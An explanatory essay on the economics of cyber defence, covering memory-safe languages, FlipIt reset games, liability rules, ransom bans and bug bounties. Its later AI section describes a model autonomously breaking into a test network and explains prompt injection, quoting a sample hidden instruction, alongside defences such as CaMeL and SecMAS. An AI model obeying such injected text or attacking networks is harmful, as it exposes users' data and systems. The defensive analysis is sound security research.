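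Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a long shift from searching for malicious software after it arrives to blocking everything by default. Under the stricter "zero trust" approach, a system checks every request, including those from inside its own network.

Memory-safe programming languages remove a family of attacks. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program write past the end of a block of memory it set aside for data, or keep using the block after giving it up. An attacker who supplies the right data may be able to exploit this to take control. Rust rules out most of these mistakes by rejecting the code before it runs or halting the program when something goes wrong.

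The best-known evidence comes from Android. The security company ThreatDown reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 by 2024. From 2019 to 2024, these flaws fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities. Google's Jeff Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the share for 2025 below 20%.

The number of memory-safety flaws fell by more than three-quarters, so their falling share can't be explained just by people finding more flaws of other kinds. It's harder to say how much of the drop is due to Rust, because there was no version of Android without Rust for comparison. Most of the drop came before 2023, when Google's own developers were still adding far more C++ to Android than Rust. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, may have contributed, along with better testing and other protections.

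Comparing the languages directly gives stronger evidence. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even if the true rate were five times higher, Rust would have a thousandth as many flaws per line. People have also had much longer to find flaws in the old code, and engineers may not have chosen at random which components to write in Rust. These factors probably explain some of the difference, but it would be surprising if they explained a factor of a thousand.

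The single Rust flaw shows that the attack has become rare but not disappeared. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked "unsafe", which lets programmers do things the language normally forbids, such as controlling hardware directly. Google found the flaw, in an image-handling component called CrabbyAVIF, before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw useless to attackers anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with zones that crash any program that accesses them. But the crash reports didn't make the cause clear, which slowed the response.

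Google also seems to have lost little usefulness by adopting Rust. Developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and reviews took about 25% less time. Adopting Rust still means learning the language and rewriting old code, which a software maker may not do unless a rule requires it.

### Resetting a system before a break-in pays

Removing moves makes a break-in less likely, but some attackers will still get in, and the most patient ones stay hidden for months. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a contest for control of a single resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost. The attacker does this by breaking in, and the defender by resetting the resource, for example by changing the password or reinstalling the server's software. Players can't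 see each other's moves and find out who was in control only when they make a move themselves. A player's score is the share of time they are in control minus the average amount they spend on moves per unit of time.

Let a day of control be worth 1, a reset cost *k*₀, and a takeover cost *k*₁. Suppose the defender resets every *d* days, starting at a random time, and the attacker knows *d* but not when the resets happen.

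1. A takeover comes at a random point between two resets, so on average the attacker keeps control for *d*/2 days.
2. The takeover costs *k*₁, so it is profitable only if *d*/2 is greater than *k*₁.
3. The defender can therefore drive the attacker out by resetting more often than once every 2*k*₁ days, which is a rate above 1/(2*k*₁).
4. Resets at that rate cost just over *k*₀/(2*k*₁) a day, so the defender keeps almost 1 − *k*₀/(2*k*₁) of the system's value.

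If a reset costs 1 and a takeover costs 4, the defender needs to reset slightly more often than every eight days and keeps 87.5% of the system's value. If a takeover costs only 0.5, the defender has to reset more than once a day, and the resets use up all of that value.

In that case, the defender does slightly better by tolerating the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues' formulas give a best rate of one reset every 16 days, and the attacker responds by taking over every four days. The defender then controls the system an eighth of the time and spends half the value of that control on resets, which leaves 6.25% of the value of full-time control.

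These results assume that the defender commits to a rate. When both sides choose at once, the defender keeps less:

| Cost of a takeover | Value kept if both choose at once | Value kept if the defender commits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 6.25% |

As in Wu and Amin's road example, a defender who hasn't committed to a strategy in advance can't keep the attacker away completely. With a takeover cost of 4 and both players choosing at the same time, the defender still resets every eight days, but the attacker breaks in about once every 32 days.

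Regular resets are much less effective if the attacker can tell when the last one happened. Someone who has stolen a password can find out by trying to log in. This attacker breaks in right after each reset and keeps control for the whole interval instead of half of it. To deter this attacker, the defender has to reset at a rate above 1/*k*₁, or more than once every four days when a takeover costs 4, and keeps only 75% of the value.

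Irregular timing recovers most of this loss. In van Dijk and colleagues' simulations, the best schedule found for these costs was a fixed wait after each reset (4.8 days here) followed by a random wait averaging about 2.2 days. The attacker could not predict the next reset and stayed out, and the defender kept about 86%. Van Dijk and colleagues haven't proved that this is the best possible kind of schedule.

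The formula in step 4 depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a defender can gain as much from cheaper resets as from more expensive attacks. If a takeover costs 0.5 but a reset costs only 0.1, the defender keeps 90%. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore see great potential in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can rebuild from a clean copy much faster than they can rebuild a physical server.

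In the model, a reset always removes the attacker, but a real reset may not. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a version in which installing a patch removes an intruder who used a published flaw but not one who used a secret flaw, so only a full reinstallation works against both. Resetting also can't take back data the attacker has already copied. And if the original flaw remains, the second break-in may be much cheaper than the first, so the defender should base the reset schedule on the cost of getting back in.

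Later researchers have relaxed some of these rules. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources and mentions a version by Pham and Cid in which players can check whether they are in control before moving. This check is valuable when resets are expensive, because the defender can skip unnecessary ones.

### Moving-target defence

A defender can also use moving-target defence, which means changing a system before anyone has broken in so that what the attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Common forms change network addresses or rotate between software configurations.

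Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adapts FlipIt to this idea. After each change, the attacker must search for an unpredictable time before taking control. Suppose the search always takes two days and a takeover costs 4. An attacker who notices each change and starts searching immediately controls the system for two days less than the interval between changes. The defender can therefore deter attacks by changing the system slightly more often than every six days, instead of every four, and keeps about 83% of the system's value instead of 75%. If a new tool cut the search to an hour, almost all of this gain would disappear.

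A server that switches addresses may drop its users' connections, though, and staff have to keep track of where everything is. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization* studied a network that hides one real machine among decoys while an attacker tests them by timing their responses or looking for differences in how they communicate. The network's best policy is to change the addresses only when a threshold is reached, because changing them constantly would waste effort when the attacker has learned very little.

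These costs continue even when no attacker appears. In the FlipIt example with a takeover cost of 4, the resets use up an eighth of the system's value every day.

### How AI changes both sides' costs

AI is quickly lowering the cost of attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost as $168 and the median time as 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

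For comparison, the AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete an earlier and much easier simulated attack. At $100 an hour, that work would cost about $2,000.

The $168 covers only the technical work, and a real attack would cost more. The Institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker would have to get around the safeguards, gain initial access and risk discovery. But even if these obstacles made nine in ten attempts fail, the computing cost per successful attack would be only about $1,680, which is very little compared with what many companies could lose.

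Attack costs may also keep falling. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task an AI model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded that trend. Task length is not the same as cost, but if attack costs halved at the same pace, the design that relied on *k* = 2.5 would fail after about six weeks, and *k* would reach 0.5 in eleven months.

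Finding and fixing flaws is getting easier too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI helps people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. That number doesn't show how much harder attacks have become, because a thousand fixes would make a big difference if there were 1,200 flaws to find, but hardly any if there were 100,000. A fix also protects only the machines whose owners install it, and attackers can use it to learn what to look for on the others.

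FlipIt gives some reason for optimism, because the defender keeps the same share of the value when both sides' costs fall by the same proportion. If AI cut the cost of a reset from 1 to 0.125 and the cost of a takeover from 4 to 0.5, the defender would still keep 87.5% of the value. But the defender would have to reset the system every day instead of every eight days, which probably requires automation.

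In the guard's game, however, the defender needs more protection to deter attacks when the cost of an attack falls, because the attacker weighs that cost against a prize that has not shrunk. When an attack costs 2.5, deterring attacks on both targets takes 0.85 of a guard. When it costs 0.5, this takes 1.45 guards, so the defender needs a second guard nearly half the time.

Defenders may not benefit from AI as much as attackers do. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that cheap models and widely available hacking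 software were reducing attackers' costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

None of the weaknesses in those attacks was new. Earlier in 2026, AI models from several companies had also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods like reusing exposed passwords or keys. Removing familiar attacks therefore still seems worthwhile, and may be more urgent now that machines can try them all cheaply.

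### Limiting what injected text can do

AI systems are also targets. An AI assistant may read web pages, e-mails and documents written by strangers, and any of these can contain hidden instructions, such as "forward the user's files to this address", an attack called prompt injection. Training the model to ignore such instructions makes the attack harder but not impossible, and an attacker can keep rewording the text with almost no effort.

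Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, instead restrict what the injected text can cause. Their system, CaMeL, splits the assistant into parts. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a report:

1. One model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that looks up the address and then sends the report.
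2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no access to e-mail or any other tool.
3. An ordinary piece of software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before any action with consequences, the software checks this record against a security policy. For example, the policy might forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted document, unless the user approves.

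Hidden instructions in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. They can still make the second model return the wrong address, so the check in step 4 is necessary. The guarantee therefore holds only if the software works correctly and the policies cover the harmful actions. An attacker can also corrupt information without triggering any action, for example by making the assistant give a false summary of the notes.

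CaMeL makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for such assistants, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and processed nearly three times as much text. It has particular trouble when the next step depends on something in a document, as when a user says "do whatever this e-mail asks". Someone also has to write the policies, and if they require the user to approve every second action, the user may start approving everything without looking.

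Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that AI agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so protecting each assistant separately may not be enough when several work together. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) consider a manager program that gives the same subtask to a group of agents and combines their answers. An attacker who controls some of the agents can send answers designed to mislead the manager. The paper's attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing methods of combining answers.

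SecMAS instead converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how similar the answers are, and selects the one closest to a sufficiently large group of the others. Suppose two of five agents are malicious, and each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the two answers closest to it. The honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the two malicious answers are identical (1.0), and an honest and a malicious answer have a similarity of 0.3. An honest answer then scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and a malicious one scores 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the manager picks an honest answer. To win, a malicious answer would have to be much more similar to an honest one, which limits how misleading it can be.

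Wang and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind. When the attacker wants any wrong answer, the selected answer still has at least a certain similarity to the correct one. When the attacker wants a particular answer, the selected answer can have at most a certain similarity to that target. In their tests, SecMAS also withstood attacks designed against it, and without an attack it was about as useful as existing methods. But it needs several agents for every subtask, which multiplies the running cost for anyone who would otherwise use one.

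Similarity in meaning is a loose standard for some tasks. Two payment instructions that differ by one digit in the account number are almost the same by this measure, but they send the money to different people. For such tasks, the manager would also need an exact check.

The guarantees also assume that most agents in the group are honest. With three malicious agents out of five, the malicious answers would score 2.0 and win. Having to take over three agents instead of one makes an attack harder if each agent must be compromised separately. But if all five run on the same model and read the same web page, one hidden instruction might compromise them all. Wang and colleagues allow the agents in a group to use different models, which should make such an attack harder, although models with similar training may still be vulnerable to the same instruction.

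## Giving many defenders a reason to protect one another

The games discussed so far have a single defender who owns everything worth attacking. Most shared systems have many owners, who decide separately how much to spend on protection. An owner who protects their own part poorly may let an attacker into the neighbours' property too, but has no reason to consider the neighbours' losses. Economists call this an externality, an effect on others that the person making the choice neither pays for nor profits from.

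### Two airlines and a suitcase

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags from connecting flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was first loaded in Malta and was transferred between planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow, and neither airport inspected it.

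Suppose there are two airlines, an explosion costs an airline 100, and screening costs 19. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in its own passengers' luggage. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that a bomb arrives in a transferred bag. A second bomb does no further damage. Each airline's expected cost is then:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
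|---|---|---|
| Screen | 19 | 19 + 10 = 29 |
| Don't screen | 20 | 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 |

Screening lowers an airline's expected cost if the other airline also screens (19 against 20), but raises it if the other doesn't (29 against 28), because a bomb transferred from the other airline would still destroy some of the planes that screening saves. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and pay 19 each, and one in which neither screens and each expects to lose 28.

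A subsidy of slightly more than 1 makes screening the best choice whatever the other airline does. A fine of the same size on airlines that don't screen works equally well, and no airline ends up paying it. The government could also promise the subsidy only to an airline that screens while the other does not. Both airlines would then screen, so the government would pay nothing.

If screening costs 24, an airline won't screen even with a promise that the other will, because it would rather accept an expected loss of 20. Both airlines would still be better off if both screened, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Only a subsidy or fine of more than 6 makes screening each airline's best choice whatever the other does.

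### When an attack can reach everyone

A bomb explodes only once, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal show that this makes a large difference as the number of owners grows. With the same numbers as before, an owner who expects nobody else to invest in protection needs a subsidy of slightly more than:

| Number of owners | Airline luggage | Computer network |
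|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 18.9 |

With 50 computers, a virus is almost certain to arrive from another machine, so protecting one achieves very little and the subsidy has to cover nearly the whole cost. Airlines differ because a dangerous bag ends up on only one plane, even when there are 50 airlines.

An organiser can save money by signing up owners one at a time. Subsidising ten computer owners at once costs about 113. If they join in turn, and each counts only on those who have already joined, the subsidies fall from 11.3 for the first owner to zero for the last, for a total of about 61. Kunreuther and Heal hope for a tipping point after which the remaining owners join without payment, but in this example only the tenth owner does.

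An industry association may be able to create the same incentive without subsidies. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could have required its members to screen luggage and to refuse transferred bags from airlines that didn't.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The amount of protection also depends on how the owners' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to distinguish three cases. In the "total effort" case, everyone's work adds to the strength of a single wall. In the "weakest link" case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the "best shot" case, only the highest of several walls matters.

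Suppose a bank and a shop share a computer system. A working system is worth 10 to the bank and 5 to the shop, and a unit of effort costs either of them 1. If the effective effort is *x*, the system works with probability 1 − e^(−*x*). If one of them pays for all the effort, it stops adding more when the chance of failure has fallen to the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of a working system, which is 10% for the bank and 20% for the shop.

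| How efforts combine | Reliability if each owner decides alone | Reliability that is best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90% | 93% |
| Weakest link | at most 80% | 87% |
| Best shot | 90% or 80% | 93% |

In the total effort case, the bank does all the work and the shop does none, which economists call free-riding. The bank still does too little, because it ignores the shop's benefit. Varian also notes that the owner who cares most will do the work even if another could do it more cheaply.

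In the weakest link case, the bank gains nothing by building its part of the wall higher than the shop's, so the shop sets the level. Every lower level, including no effort, is also an equilibrium, because neither owner wants to build higher than the other.

Varian treats the best shot case as identical to total effort, but this example has a second equilibrium, in which the shop does the work and the bank gets 80% reliability for free. That reliability is worth 8 to the bank. Raising reliability to 90% would cost the bank 2.3 and leave it with only 6.7.

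Committing first helps a defender against an attacker, but it can make a group of defenders worse off. In the total effort case, a bank that moves first can announce that it will do nothing. The shop then has to protect the system alone, and reliability falls from 90% to 80%. Varian advises making the owner with less at stake move first.

Weakest-link systems also get harder to protect as they grow. If each of 100 owners has a 99% chance of doing their part, the chance that all of them do is only 37%.

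### When protection sends the attacker next door

In these models, the chance of an attack doesn't depend on which owners are protected. If the attacker instead looks for the easiest target, the result changes, because one owner's protection can make an attack on the neighbours more likely.

*Blue versus Red*, by Fultz and Grossklags, includes a "weakest target" game in which the attacker always succeeds against the least protected owners and leaves the rest alone. Suppose there are two shops, and a break-in costs its victim 100. If one shop spends 30 on protection, the other wants to spend 31. Fultz and Grossklags found that no fixed spending levels are stable in such a game, so the owners have to randomise how much they spend.

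With two shops, each owner spends a random amount between 0 and 100 on protection, averaging 50. The attacker still breaks into one shop, so each owner also loses an average of 50 to break-ins. If neither owner had spent anything on protection, each would have lost only the 50 from break-ins. The two owners together gain nothing from the protection, but neither can safely stop paying for it.

Backups can limit this race. Suppose an owner can pay 40 for backups that make a break-in harmless. Each owner then buys them 60% of the time and otherwise spends up to 40 on protection. The average total cost per owner falls from 100 to 40. Backups also don't push the attacker towards other owners.

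The outcome is better when protection can stop the attack instead of only redirecting it. Everyone buying full protection is then an equilibrium, as long as it costs less than the backups.

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, studied attacks that spread from one owner to another. In one example, two connected owners each choose a probability of being immune. The best probability for the two together is 63%. If the attacker picks a victim at random, their formulas give 59%, because each owner ignores the protection its immunity gives the other. If the attacker chooses strategically, they report an equilibrium of 66%, because each owner also wants the attacker to target the other.

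Whether owners spend too little or too much on security depends partly on how easily the attacker can switch targets. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that owners in symmetric networks spend too much when switching is easy enough and too little when it is very hard. A subsidy that corrects underspending when switching is very hard would therefore worsen overspending when it is easy.

Some owners can spend too much even when attacks are random. In another of their examples, one owner at the centre of a network has links to four others:

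| | Immunity at the centre | Immunity of each other owner | Expected infections | Infections plus cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner decides alone | 20% | 100% | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Best for all five | 100% | 20% | 0.64 | 1.04 |

If the owner at the centre does little, the other four have to protect themselves heavily. This results in fewer infections than in the best arrangement, but the owners spend far too much on prevention, so a regulator who counted only infections would choose the wrong arrangement.

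### Insurance

Offering lower premiums to customers who take precautions doesn't solve the airlines' problem. If one airline's insurer expects the other airline not to screen, screening would cut the insured airline's expected loss from 28 to 10. The insurer can therefore offer a discount of at most 18, which doesn't cover the screening cost of 19.

A single insurer for both airlines could require both to screen. Expected claims would then fall by 28 per airline, more than enough to pay for the screening. Kunreuther and Heal envisage this insurer as a monopoly or a public insurance programme.

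Insurance can also discourage screening. If the insurer can't see whether the airlines are careful, they have less reason to pay for screening, because the insurer covers the loss anyway. The equilibrium in which both airlines screen may then disappear.

### Making someone pay for the damage

An alternative is to make an airline pay for the damage its unscreened bags do to others. When the other airline screens, an airline that doesn't would expect to lose 20 on its own planes and pay 10 for damage to the other's, a total of 30, compared with the 19 it costs to screen.

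Kunreuther and Heal doubt that this would work well in practice, because finding the cause of a loss can be slow and expensive. Investigators needed months to identify the bag that destroyed Pan Am 103. The law may also limit liability. Kunreuther and Heal quote a New York ruling that someone who negligently starts a fire is liable to the owner of the building where it begins, but not to the owners of buildings it spreads to.

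The right rule also depends on how efforts combine. In Varian's total effort case, it is enough to make the owner who can prevent failures most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. The other owners receive full compensation and do nothing, but their effort isn't needed.

The same rule would fail in the weakest link case, because an owner who expects full compensation has no reason to maintain their part of the wall, and a gap there ruins the whole defence. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only owners who fall short of it have to pay. If the court sets the standard at the level that gives the bank and the shop 87% reliability, neither gains by doing less while the other meets it. The owners also learn from the standard which of the many possible levels to expect from each other.

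The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and puts liability on manufacturers instead of neighbours. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply security updates. A hacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce that liability, but the injured person's carelessness can. Courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, which partly answers Kunreuther and Heal's worry about finding the cause.

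The directive covers only a small part of the externality, though. People can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but companies can't claim. If criminals use a badly made camera to attack a company's website, the company gets nothing from the camera's maker under these rules. There is no evidence yet of the directive's effects, because it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

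### Owners who can stay out

Owners could in principle agree to pay one another for better protection, with those who benefit most paying those whose protection matters most. But an owner who refuses to join still benefits from everyone else's protection, which makes such an agreement difficult.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no system of payments can guarantee three things at once in every network: the best total level of protection, voluntary participation, and no need for outside money. One proof uses a hub connected to several branches, where the hub's protection helps every branch but each branch's protection helps only itself and the hub.

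Suppose there are nine branches, and each of the ten owners would lose 100 without protection. Each unit of protection costs 20 and cuts the remaining loss by about 63%.

| | Hub's spending | Expected loss of each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hub considers only its own loss | 32 | 20 |
| Best for all ten owners | 78 | 2 |

1. The better arrangement raises the hub's total cost from 52 to 80, so the hub will join only if it receives at least 28.
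2. Each branch gains 18, or 162 for all nine, so there seems to be plenty of money to pay the hub.
3. But if one branch refuses to pay, the hub and the other eight still want nearly as much protection. The branch that stayed out then expects to lose 2.22 instead of 2.
4. Each branch will therefore pay at most 0.22 to join. The nine branches together contribute 2, and the organiser is 26 short.

The scheme would save the ten owners 134 in total, but they won't pay for it voluntarily.

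Naghizadeh and Liu compare two well-known payment schemes that both achieve the best level of protection if everyone takes part. The "Pivotal" mechanism gives everyone a reason to join but may need outside money. The "Externality" mechanism always balances its budget, but some owners may prefer to leave.

A mobile phone network doesn't have this problem, because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Some security networks may avoid it too. Naghizadeh and Liu proved only that no scheme works in every case, and they found cases in which both of their schemes succeed, usually where an owner who left would have to invest heavily in their own protection.

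The other solution is to penalize defenders who stay out. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) describes a scheme that achieves the best level of protection with a balanced budget, but assumes that something outside the scheme ensures participation. For example, a government might refuse to do business with anyone who doesn't join. The airline association's refusal to accept unscreened bags would work in the same way.

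### Minimum standards

The EU Cyber Resilience Act uses access to the European market for this purpose. It sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, and manufacturers can avoid them only by not selling those products in the EU.

The Act is only partly in operation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw. Most of the other duties, including the rules on product design and maintenance, start on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

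Reporting is an example of an externality, because a warning helps other companies protect themselves but may embarrass the manufacturer that sends it. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have mostly shared such information voluntarily until now. Because a warning could also help attackers if it leaked before a fix was ready, the European Commission allows the national team that receives a report to delay sharing it with other countries in exceptional cases.

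Three months of reporting is too short to show whether the Act reduces attacks, and the available evidence is about readiness. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a higher share than the year before. The deadline may have raised awareness since then, but a rule can't do much for security while most of the people it covers don't know about it.

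### When better devices make owners relax

A minimum standard may achieve less than expected if owners respond by taking less care. Pawlick and Zhu (2017) studied this problem for cheap connected devices, such as heating controllers, in *Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games*. Criminals hijack many of these devices to form a botnet that can overwhelm a website or perhaps a power grid. In 2016, the Mirai botnet, which spread by trying factory-set passwords, used about 100,000 devices to attack Dyn, a company that Twitter and Reddit relied on to direct visitors to their sites.

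In Pawlick and Zhu's model, malware tries to log in to a random number of devices, drawn from a Poisson distribution. After several failed attempts, it can persist or give up. Poorly secured devices accept the login either way. Better-secured devices can flag it as suspicious, and their owners choose whether to lock the user out. An owner can't be sure that a flagged login is malicious, because real users forget their passwords too. This makes the model a signalling game, in which one side has to judge the other from imperfect evidence.

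Suppose an owner gains 1 from admitting a real user and loses 4 from admitting malware. The malware's operator gains 1 from each infected device and loses 1 from each lockout. Secured devices flag every malicious login and some logins by real users.

| Share of devices that are secured | How often owners lock out flagged logins | Malicious share of flagged logins |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | always | more than 20% |
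| 60% | 83% | 20% |
| 80% | 63% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% |

When only 40% of devices are secured, the malware always persists because most attempts succeed. Once more than half are secured, the operator starts to hold back. But if less than 20% of flagged logins are malicious, owners prefer to let everyone in. The malicious share therefore settles at 20%, where owners are indifferent between locking logins out and letting them in. Securing more devices then leads owners to lock out fewer logins, so half of the malware's attempts still succeed.

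The same logic applies in Tsebelis's audit game, where a higher fine reduced audits but not attacks. Pawlick and Zhu propose a similar remedy, which is to reward owners for active defence, such as reporting suspicious logins to an internet provider. If a false report costs the owner 1 and a correct one earns 4, the malicious share again settles at 20%. A reward of 19 lowers it to 5%, and larger rewards can lower it as far as the designer likes, provided that reports hurt the operator enough. As with auditors who keep the fines, someone might invent attacks to collect the reward.

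The pessimistic result depends on owners adjusting their behaviour to the threat, but most people probably never change the lockout setting on a heating controller. If the manufacturer chooses the setting and the law requires a strict one, owners have much less opportunity to relax their security. This favours rules like the Cyber Resilience Act's, which bind manufacturers, over rules that only require owners to buy better devices. Manufacturers might still choose looser settings to avoid complaints from locked-out customers, so the rule has to cover the setting as well as the ability to detect an attack.

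### Banning ransom payments

When criminals lock a company's files, paying the ransom may save the company, but it makes the next attack more worthwhile. Suppose the ransom is 30, a victim who refuses loses 50, and each attack costs the criminals 12. Every victim would rather pay, but attacks are profitable only if more than 40% of victims do.

| Share of victims who pay | Criminals' profit per attack | Average loss per victim |
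|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 38 |
| 45% | 1.5 | 41 |
| 35% | −1.5, so attacks stop | no victims |

A ban protects everyone if it stops enough payments, but one that people often ignore is worse than none in this example, because the attacks continue and more victims suffer the larger loss. Criminals can also respond by asking for less or by threatening to publish stolen data. Victims who pay in secret may avoid telling the police about the attack.

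Existing bans on ransom payments are narrow. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws that stop state agencies and local governments from paying. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other victims to tell the government before they pay.

A partial ban works best if criminals can tell who is covered, because they can then avoid organisations that won't pay. But they may attack private companies instead, which makes the ban another form of protection that diverts attacks to others. If criminals can't tell who is covered, the ban has to work by lowering the overall share of victims who pay, and there may be too few public bodies to bring that share below the threshold.

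There is little good evidence on whether the bans work. Public bodies in two American states account for a tiny share of ransom payments, so even a successful ban there would hardly change criminals' total income. It is also difficult to compare attacks before and after the laws, because many victims never report being attacked, and a ban gives those who pay another reason to stay silent.

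## Bug bounties and forfeitable deposits

Most attackers have not agreed to any of the defender's rules. Two schemes partly address this by giving potential attackers a reason to agree. A bug bounty pays people who find security flaws to report them to the system's owner. A forfeitable deposit requires people to put down money before they can use or help run a system, and they lose it if they break the rules.

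### Reporting a flaw or selling it

Someone who finds a flaw can report it for a bounty *B* or sell it to criminals for a price *S*. Let *q* be the chance that the authorities catch the seller, who then loses the payment and also pays a penalty *F*. Reporting is at least as good as selling if

*B* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *S* − *q* × *F*

If a sale pays 200,000 but the seller has a 10% chance of being caught, losing that payment and owing a 300,000 penalty, the sale is worth 180,000 − 30,000 = 150,000 on average, and the bounty must reach that amount. Doubling the penalty lowers the necessary bounty to 120,000, and doubling the chance of being caught instead lowers it to 100,000.

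Many finders would never sell to criminals and would report a flaw for a small reward for their time. Others can sell legally to brokers who supply governments, and because they run no risk, they would want the full 200,000. The owner can't tell these people apart, and a bounty high enough for the least scrupulous overpays everyone else. Suppose ten people each find a different flaw. Nine would report for 5,000, and the tenth would sell to criminals unless the bounty were at least 150,000. A bounty of 5,000 costs the owner 45,000 and lets one flaw reach criminals. A bounty of 150,000 costs 1.5 million and stops the sale. The higher bounty is worthwhile only if the attack it prevents would cost the owner more than the extra 1.455 million.

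The finder also has to trust the owner, who sees the details of the flaw before deciding what to pay. A finder who expects to get nothing one time in four will want a bounty of 200,000 instead of 150,000. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for each kind of flaw, but its reviewers set the final amount. As with the guard's published odds, how much finders can trust the table depends on Google's record of keeping to it.

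### Duplicate reports and the size of rewards

Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, which wastes a lot of work on flaws that are easy to find. Suppose anyone who spends a day looking will find a certain flaw, a day's work costs 100, and the bounty is 1,000. People will keep joining the search until each has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Ten people then do the same work to find one flaw. A bounty of 2,000 would attract twenty people, who would still find only that flaw.

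Extra searchers help much more when a flaw is hard to find. If each searcher has an independent 1% chance of finding it, ten have a 9.6% chance and twenty have 18.2%. Criminals also tend to pay most for serious flaws that few people can find. These are both reasons to offer a few large rewards rather than many small ones, but a programme that paid only for the most serious flaws would give ordinary users little reason to report a problem they found by accident. Large rewards also tempt people to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. The Linux news site LWN quotes a remark that every report arrives labelled "critical" because people hope for a big payment.

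*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to test the effect of larger rewards. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for the least important systems unchanged. The study covers 957 flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

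Reports of real flaws rose by about 37% a month, although the statistical tests could not establish that the new rewards caused the overall rise. The evidence is stronger for the most valuable reports. Flaws in the most important systems rose by three a month, and two Google programmes that had kept their old rewards saw no significant increase. For two other groups of valuable reports, the figures were:

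| | Flaws per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 |
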